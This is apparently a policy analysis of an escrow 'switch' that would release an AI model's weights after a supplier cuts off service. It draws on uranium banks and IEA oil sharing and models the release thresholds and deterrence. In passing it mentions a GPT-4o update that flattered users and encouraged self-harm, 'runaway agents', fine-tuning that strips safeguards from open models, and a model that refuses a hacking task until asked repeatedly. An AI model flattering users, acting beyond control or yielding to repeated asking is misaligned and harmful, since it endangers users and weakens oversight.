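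Neither uranium reserve provides evidence of how its test works in practice. The bank in Kazakhstan opened in December 2019, and the plant that stores its uranium later said nobody had requested any, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. No withdrawal from Angarsk is publicly known either.

The IAEA can use a loose test because a mistaken delivery uses up a limited amount of uranium, which the country pays to replace. A mistaken release of weights is permanent, so an AI agreement has to address why service stopped, a question the uranium bank avoids. The agreement can still copy the bank's use of a named decision-maker who applies published criteria and does not need the consent of the state under suspicion.

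### A procedure for AI access

The proposed procedure below combines the claim and deadline of software escrow with the independent decision of the uranium bank. The time periods are examples.

1. Only the recipient that signed the agreement may file a claim, and only after the independent tester's queries have failed for seven days. It may file while heartbeats are still arriving, in case they are forged.
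2. The recipient submits the tester's results, proof that it has paid or tried to pay, and evidence that its own networks were working. It must also show that it tried to buy the same model through a reseller.
3. The panel delivers the claim to the supplier by several routes, including by hand. The supplier has ten working days to answer.
4. In its answer the supplier must identify the fault, give a date for the repair, name the contractors and open its access records to inspectors. If it relies on a government order, it must supply the text.
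5. The panel decides within another 20 working days. The key holders release their shares only if it finds that the supplier, or the state whose law binds it, withheld a service that the supplier could have provided.

Without extensions this takes about seven weeks. If the supplier restores full service at any point before the decision, the claim lapses.

The second step is limited to the same model because the uranium bank's version of the rule would be too strict. One supplier's uranium can replace another's, but a rival AI model may not be an adequate substitute. A recipient can nearly always buy some rival model, so hardly any claim would succeed if that disqualified the recipient.

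The panel has to decide whether the supplier could have provided the service, including whether it caused its own inability to do so. A supplier that had given the recipient's chips to someone else could have provided the service, and so could a pipeline operator with spare turbines. The panel does not have to decide what the supplier or its government was trying to achieve, and neither did the committee that ruled on Russia's missed bond payment.

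In software escrow, a supplier's bare denial stops the release, but here it would not. The supplier has to give an explanation that outsiders can test, including a repair date. If the date passes without a repair, the panel should ask for a new explanation and compare it with the old one. A series of different explanations, such as Gazprom's in 2022, counts against the supplier but isn't conclusive, because a machine can have several faults.

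The 60-day pause suggested earlier would apply to government orders, but they need a further rule because a government might forbid the supplier to show anyone the text. Under a British-led proposal for nuclear fuel, set out in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), the supplier state promises not to revoke an export licence unless its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require it. An AI agreement could likewise grant the pause only to orders based on published rules, so a secret order would not delay the release. A government could still publish a new rule and apply it the same day, unless the agreement fixed the standards at signing.

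Releasing the weights automatically when the supplier does not answer a claim would be too dangerous. The disaster that stopped the heartbeat may also have kept the claim from reaching anyone, in which case the supplier's silence adds no evidence of a real cutoff. A supplier that does not answer should lose its right to contest the recipient's evidence, but the panel must still rule on the claim.

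The panel can tell a real cutoff from a technical failure by checking whether the supplier is still serving other customers. A supplier that is still running the model at home can also respond to a claim. If it ignores the claim for ten working days while its domestic customers still have the model, the panel should treat this as a refusal and confirm the cutoff. If no customers in any country have the service, the panel should send inspectors to the supplier's offices and extend the deadline until they report.

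## How long should the switch wait, and does caution destroy the guarantee?

Even with a careful estimate of the chance that a cutoff is real, a panel has to decide how high that chance must be before the key holders release the weights. That threshold depends on how much worse it would be to release the weights by mistake than to withhold them after a real cutoff.

### The bar for release

Let p be the probability that the cutoff is real. If it is actually a technical failure, releasing the weights does more damage than withholding them, and F is the difference. If the cutoff is real, withholding the weights does more damage than releasing them, and M is the difference. The expected extra loss is then (1 − p)F if the panel releases and pM if it does not. It should release only if

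pM > (1 − p)F, which means p > F/(F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the bar is 50%. If a false trigger is nine times as bad as a missed one, the bar is 90%. In that case, the panel in the earlier example, which reached 89%, should keep the weights locked.

Nobody can measure F and M precisely, and each side has a reason to distort them. A recipient that receives the weights by mistake gains a model, so it will play down F. The supplier loses nothing from a missed trigger, so it will play down M. The people whom thieves might attack with a stolen copy take no part in the negotiation. The parties should therefore set the threshold when they sign, before either knows which error it will want to excuse.

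M can also be negative. Suppose that after a real cutoff the weights would be worth 5 to the recipient but would expose everyone else to harm worth 8. M is then −3, and no evidence can justify a release, because releasing the weights would make things worse by 3 even if the panel were certain of the cutoff. Dividing by F + M no longer gives a meaningful bar. The result is 150% when F is 9 and −200% when F is 2, and the negative figure could be misread as permission to release every time.

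If M is negative, sensible key holders would refuse to release the weights after a cutoff, and a supplier that foresaw this would not be deterred. The key holders would release the weights only if they had committed to it in advance. They could agree to consider only whether the cutoff was real, and to pay a heavy penalty if it was and they withheld their key shares.

Such a commitment can still be reasonable if it prevents enough cutoffs. Suppose each cutoff causes a loss of 20, and the threat of release lowers the chance of one during the agreement from 20% to 5%. Without the switch, the expected loss is 4. With the switch, the release adds 3 to the loss from each cutoff, so the expected loss is 5% of 23, or about 1.2. False triggers would cancel the benefit if they added more than about 2.8 to the expected loss. But the people who would bear much of the harm from a release never agreed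 to the threat, and the calculation fails if the threat does not deter cutoffs.

### How much danger does a release add?

The best evidence on the danger comes from open-weight models. An escrow would give the weights to one recipient, so open release corresponds to the worst case, in which the recipient leaks them or has them stolen.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how users can remove a model's built-in safeguards by *fine-tuning*, or training it further on their own examples. A developer also cannot withdraw an open model. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, it restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that users were downloading more than three million times a month.

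The safeguards inside recent open models are also weak. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with hacking tasks, but agreed when asked a few more times. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of GLM-5.3, another Chinese open model. The model used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each.

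Some people in the industry think open weights help defenders as much as they help attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's runaway agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, answers that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both arguments apply to an escrow, but a release to one recipient helps only that recipient defend itself, while a leak would make the weights available to attackers everywhere.

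The extra danger does not last long, however, because open models soon catch up. On AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the gap in general ability at four months in May 2026 and the cyber gap at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* suggests, though, that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

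Once an open model is as good as the one in escrow, releasing the escrowed weights adds little danger or protection, because both an attacker and the recipient could download the open model instead. According to the German Marshall Fund, the best Chinese models reportedly already do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls cannot restrict them.

F and M therefore both shrink. If F falls from 90 to 9 and M falls from 10 to 1, the bar stays at 90%, but either mistake does a tenth of the damage. They may shrink at different speeds, though. A ministry that has built its software around one model would pay to keep it even if a rival was as good, and old weights might still reveal design secrets that the supplier uses in its new models.

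### When it pays to wait

A panel may be right to wait even after the probability has passed the bar, because it can still release the weights next week but can never take them back. Waiting is worthwhile if the panel is likely enough to learn in the coming week that the cutoff was not real.

Let r be the chance that a technical failure that has lasted this long will end in the next week, and let w be what a week's delay costs if the cutoff is real. Waiting one more week saves (1 − p)rF on average and costs pw. The panel should therefore stop waiting when

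p > rF/(rF + w)

Suppose F is 90, M is 10, r is 20% and w is 0.5. The second bar is then about 97.3%. A panel that puts p at 95% has passed the first bar but should wait, because another week would avoid an expected loss of 0.9 and add one of about 0.48. Each week without a repair makes a technical failure less likely. After three weeks p reaches 97.4%, and the panel should release.

If the recipient's hospitals were under attack and each week of delay caused a loss of 5, the second bar would drop to 78%. A panel that was 95% confident would then clear both that bar and the first bar of 90%, so it should release the weights at once. The second bar also drops if nobody expects to learn anything more. If the supplier says a missing part will arrive on Tuesday, the panel should wait until Wednesday, but it has little reason to wait if the supplier has stopped giving dates.

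This calculation leaves out the possibility that a real cutoff also ends, perhaps through a deal between governments, which would make waiting more attractive. It also treats F and M as constant, although fast progress in AI reduces both over time.

That erosion limits how long a switch can usefully wait. The procedure proposed in the last section takes about seven weeks. A 60-day pause for a government order brings the total to 109 days, or more than three and a half months. If the model was two months old when service stopped, the recipient would get it more than five months after its launch. By most of the estimates above, an equally good open model would be available by then or within weeks. If open models lag by closer to eight months, the weights would still be worth having. Even so, if the switch waited a year, the recipient could probably download an equally good model for free by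 the time the weights arrived.

### Steps between silence and release

The recipient suffers from the first day without service because, as Leicht points out in *Import Imperatives*, a country cannot stockpile AI capability as it can oil. The panel could wait longer if someone supplied a temporary service, which would lower w. If w fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example, the threshold for ending the wait would rise from 97.3% to 99.4%.

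An agreement could therefore put several reversible steps before the release. The timings are examples, counted from the day service stops.

| Step | Start | Condition | Damage if there was no cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Day 1 | A missed heartbeat or failed test | A few telephone calls |
| Inquiry | Day 7 | A week of failed tests and a claim by the recipient | Staff time and legal fees |
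| Interim service from a standby host | Day 10 | Service still down, whatever the cause | The cost of computing power and a small risk of theft |
| Use inside a guarded facility | Day 28 | A real cutoff more likely than not | A larger risk of theft |
| Release of the weights | Day 49 | A finding by the panel that meets the agreed bar | Permanent loss of control |

The *standby host*, a company in a third country, would run the model on sealed machines and serve the recipient over the internet. The key holders would send their shares to those machines rather than to the recipient. The host could keep the supplier's safety filters running, and it would stop serving the recipient when the original service returned.

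The case for interim service does not depend on whether the outage was deliberate, because a hospital without the model is equally badly off after a fire and after an embargo. Suppose six weeks of interim service are worth 3 to the recipient, and the host has a 2% chance of leaking the weights, which would cause a loss of 90. The expected loss from a leak is 1.8, so the service is worth providing even if the panel is sure the outage is an accident. If the chance of a leak were 4%, the expected loss would be 3.6, and the host should offer an older or open model instead.

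The host needs many chips that it can free at short notice, which would be expensive. It must also be beyond the reach of the government that ordered the cutoff. In June 2026 an American-owned host could not lawfully have offered Fable 5 to foreigners. A host that offered older Anthropic models would have added little, because Anthropic was still serving them.

In the guarded facility, the recipient's staff would use the model while inspectors controlled what went in and out. The recipient could adapt the model to confidential data that it would never send to a host abroad, but it couldn't copy the weights. Developers already limit access in similar ways for other reasons. Casper and colleagues describe *staged deployment*, in which a developer gives limited access before an open release and watches for unexpected uses. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers of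 openness that depend on how safe a model has proved to be. In an escrow, the tiers would instead depend on how strong the evidence of a cutoff was.

These steps make the final release harder to justify. If the guarded facility already gives the recipient most of what it needs, M might fall from 10 to 3, and with F still at 90 the bar would rise from 90% to about 97%. The facility might be enough for some recipients, but it depends on inspectors and spare parts from abroad, so a determined supplier state could close it too. A supplier also has less reason to keep the original service running if it expects to lose only some business to the facility.

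### Does every safeguard help the supplier stall?

A sceptical recipient could object that these precautions let the supplier control whether the weights are released. The supplier can obstruct an inquiry, and if the rule favours waiting for repairs, it can delay release by promising them. If the switch pauses for government orders, governments have a reason to issue more of them. Leicht makes a similar point about the oil trade, where exporters can always feign constraints that lie outside the contract. With enough safeguards, the switch may protect the recipient little better than a lawsuit would.

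A simple model of deterrence shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose that the supplier gains 10 by cutting the recipient off and loses 40 if the key holders release the weights. If q is the chance of release after a cutoff, the supplier expects to lose 40q. It is better off keeping the service on if

40q > 10, which means q > 25%

The switch does not have to work every time. If a panel recognised only half of real cutoffs, the supplier would still face an expected loss of 20, twice what it could gain.

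A panel's q can fall below 25% more easily than this suggests. In the earlier example, three signs together brought the probability to 89%. If the signs were independent, all three would appear after only 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24% of real cutoffs, so a panel that released the weights only when it saw all three would narrowly fail to deter. The panel could raise q by accepting weaker evidence, but that would also cause more false triggers. The power to get stronger evidence from inside the supplier therefore matters more to the guarantee than a willingness to accept weaker evidence.

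Delay weakens the guarantee more than requiring proof does, because the weights lose value while the panel deliberates. In the table, we assume that the supplier's loss from a release halves every six months.

| Time until release | Supplier's loss | Chance of release needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25% |
| 7 weeks | 33 | 30% |
| 109 days | 26 | 38% |
| 6 months | 20 | 50% |
| 1 year | 10 | No chance is high enough |

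On these numbers, the seven-week procedure weakens the guarantee only a little, and the 60-day pause weakens it somewhat more. Even a panel that always reaches the right answer won't deter a supplier that can stall for a year. Each stage therefore needs a deadline that the supplier cannot extend by its own conduct. The one extension in the proposed procedure, for inspections when nobody anywhere has service, should also have a limit.

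Interim service also makes stalling less profitable. If the recipient has a tolerable substitute from the tenth day, the supplier might gain only 4 by cutting off service, and a 10% chance of an immediate release would be enough to deter it.

Caution can even strengthen deterrence, because a supplier that may lose its weights by accident has less to lose by misbehaving. If q₀ is the chance of a release when the supplier keeps its promise, the condition becomes

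40(q − q₀) > 10

q would have to exceed 43% if the chance of a false trigger were 18%, but only 26% if that chance were 1%. In the extreme case, a timer that went off at random would not deter anyone.

### Where the deterrence model could be wrong

The model treats the supplier as one decision-maker, but in June 2026 the government gave the order and the company would have lost the weights. If officials care about only a quarter of the company's loss, they count a release as a loss of 10, and no probability of release deters them. Officials acting in a hurry may not make the calculation. The model is more convincing for slow, planned coercion, where somebody has time to work out the consequences.

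Deterrence depends more on the supplier's belief about q than on q's true value, so a secret procedure would deter less than a public one, even if it worked better. A recipient can influence the supplier's belief by having the panel publish its criteria and by letting the supplier watch the key holders rehearse with a harmless model.

The gain of 10 must also be net of the damage a cutoff would do to the supplier without a switch. Leicht expects that damage to be enormous, because a complete cutoff would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. If so, most suppliers would already lose by cutting a recipient off. The switch would change the decision only if the supplier state valued the cutoff enough to accept that damage but not enough to lose the weights as well.

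Leicht distinguishes a full cutoff, which he compares with Russia's use of gas, from two milder dangers. A supplier might raise its prices, as software companies do, or restrict supply, as the oil exporters' group OPEC does. Deterring a full cutoff could push suppliers towards these milder options. If restricting supply gains a supplier 3 and carries a 5% chance of release, the expected loss is only 2, so the restriction is still profitable. Financial penalties suit the milder dangers better than releasing weights does, and in this example any fine above 1 would make the restriction unprofitable.

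A supplier could also weaken the guarantee before any dispute by depositing only weaker models. To deter, the loss from a release must exceed the gain from a cutoff divided by q:

L > 10/q

If q is 50%, the supplier must stand to lose more than 20 from the deposit's release. An old model worth 8 would not deter the supplier even if release were certain. The agreement can require the supplier to deposit the same model that the recipient uses, and the auditor can use fingerprints to check this. The supplier can respond by selling that recipient only its weaker models.

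A higher risk of false triggers gives the supplier more reason to deposit a weaker model. Suppose the contract earns the supplier 2 and its best model is worth 40. If the chance of a false trigger is 18%, the expected loss on that model is 7.2, so the supplier will refuse to deposit it. It would accept the risk only for a model worth about 11 or less, and depositing such a model would deter a cutoff only if release after a real cutoff was more than 90% likely. If the chance of a false trigger is 1%, the expected loss on the best model is 0.4, so the supplier can deposit it and still come out ahead. A recipient that insists on a switch that triggers very quickly may therefore end up with a guarantee for a model it hardly wants.

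A recipient may still prefer to buy the newest model without a guarantee for ordinary work and keep an older model in escrow for services that must not stop. Leicht recommends something similar without escrow, combining a small amount of secure national infrastructure with a developer in a friendly country, such as France's Mistral, whose models would be good enough in an emergency.

### The oil-sharing trigger that never fired

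Governments have tried to design a trigger that would work without a political decision. After Arab exporters imposed an oil embargo in 1973, industrial countries could not respond together because the organisation they cooperated through required unanimity. In 1974 they founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and agreed to share oil if supplies to the whole group fell by 7%. A second trigger protected any single member that lost more than 7% of its normal consumption.

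The IEA's history of its first twenty years explains how the founders kept politics out of the decision to share oil. The agency's staff, not its member governments, would determine whether a shortage had reached the trigger level. If it had, sharing would begin within 24 days unless about three-quarters of the members, with at least 60% of the votes, blocked it. Neither the United States nor the European Union's members as a group could block it alone. A reluctant government therefore needed a large majority to stop sharing, whereas under a unanimity rule its own vote would have been enough.

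The trigger still needed judgement. In June 1980 the agency's executive director, Ulf Lantzke, wrote to members that the trigger covered politically motivated export cuts, wars and major natural disasters, but not strikes, "ordinary operational difficulties", or shortages that would soon end anyway. To apply the last exclusion, someone had to predict when supplies would return. Nobody could reliably make the same kind of prediction about service during the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5.

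Lantzke's letter followed the system's first real test. The revolution in Iran nearly stopped its oil exports in December 1978, and in May 1979 Sweden asked for help because its shortfall had passed 7%. No other member had made a formal request by the mid-1990s. The governing board found too little support for the request and sent it back to the staff, who blamed the shortage on severe weather, price controls and technical problems, including a fault in Soviet deliveries. These causes soon eased, and the agency never activated the system. A purely automatic rule would have made other countries divert oil to Sweden for a shortage that was about to end.

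The trigger also failed in the opposite direction, by not firing when oil prices roughly doubled during 1979 and reached about $40 a barrel on the spot market in late 1980. The group's shortage never came close to 7%. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System* argues that this was bound to happen, because in a working market a buyer that loses one supplier bids for oil from another. The shortage then raises the price for everyone instead of leaving one country short of oil, so a rigid 7% rule might never apply. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, also found errors in the data the trigger relied on.

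Members were reluctant to use such a heavy remedy even when they could. In December 1980 ministers agreed on lighter measures, such as drawing down oil stocks and discouraging panic buying, partly to keep any country from needing the trigger. In 1981 and 1984 they added flexible procedures that work below 7%. If an escrow's only remedy is drastic, key holders could likewise keep finding reasons not to use it.

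Every emergency release of oil stocks since then has depended on human judgment. IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* says that the agency's staff weigh the lost supply against commercial stocks and spare production, and that consultations should take a couple of days. The six releases so far have varied in speed. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the agency did not act until January 1991. In October, Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) complained of the agency's "dawdling" and called the 7% figure arbitrary.

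The agency was much faster in 2026. According to MEES, an energy newsletter, the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February closed the Strait of Hormuz and removed about 15 million barrels a day from the market. Eleven days later, the agency's 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels, in less than half the time the automatic procedure allowed. But this shortage was obvious. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, and an Unprecedented Energy Crunch* estimated that the closure could cut off about 20% of the oil the world consumes, compared with 7% during the 1970s embargo. The shortage also threatened every member, and Iran had no vote. An AI panel would often have to judge a less obvious case, under pressure from a supplier state that some of its members' governments depended on.

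Delivery was slower than the decision. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reported in mid-October that IEA members had released about 330 million barrels. A week earlier, members had agreed to speed up the rest and put diesel first because its price had reached records in many markets, according to Abnett and Hansen's *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (2026). Similarly, a recipient could win its case in seven weeks and then spend months finding chips, unless a standby host already had them.

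The comparison is limited because a mistaken release of oil costs money, and governments can refill the tanks. Yet even though they could repair a mistake, governments chose judgement over an automatic rule. An escrow should copy the default in the 1974 design, so that if nobody reaches a decision in time, the next reversible step begins anyway. If the supplier stalled, the recipient would still be using a standby host on day 10, and the supplier would need a majority of the panel to keep the recipient out of the guarded facility on day 28.

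### The case for full automation

A timer's great advantage over a panel is that nobody can threaten it. A supplier state willing to cut off an ally would also be willing to pressure a panel's members, their banks and their governments. The panel might also honestly believe that a little more diplomacy would help, as the governments that waited through the autumn of 1990 may have done. If the supplier expects this, it will estimate q to be well below the panel's real ability to recognise a cutoff. If it thinks the panel will lose its nerve four times out of five, q is at most 20% and the switch no longer deters.

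Automation matters most when M is negative. People who can see that a release would do more harm than good will look for a way to avoid it, and they may be right to. If the key holders' machines follow a published rule, they will send the shares anyway, so the supplier has to take the threat seriously.

Advocates of automation can also defend it on safety grounds. If release after a cutoff is almost certain, the supplier's loss from release needs to be only a little more than 10 to deter a cutoff. With a judged switch and q at 50%, the loss must be more than 20. An automatic switch could therefore hold an older, less dangerous model, so a mistaken release would do less damage. Small countries might also prefer an automatic switch because they could not afford a panel of experts on permanent call.

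This is a good argument if some models are old enough to be fairly safe but still valuable enough for the threat of release to deter the supplier. There may not be many such models. A model stops being dangerous mainly when open models catch up with it, and by then releasing it would do the supplier little harm. The argument works best for a supplier whose old weights would reveal trade secrets to competitors but would give criminals nothing new.

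Automation is also less certain than it looks. Forged heartbeats or a government order to the key holders can block a release, and sabotage can trigger one. A timer cannot account for a suspension that is about to end. A 14-day timer would have released Fable 5 four days before Washington lifted its controls.

For an older model, a fully automatic switch with a timeout of two months or more is reasonable if the supplier accepts the risk that a false trigger will release the weights. For frontier weights, the alarm, the interim service and the move to a guarded facility can run on timers, but the final release should require a finding that the cutoff was real, made by a deadline that the supplier cannot change.
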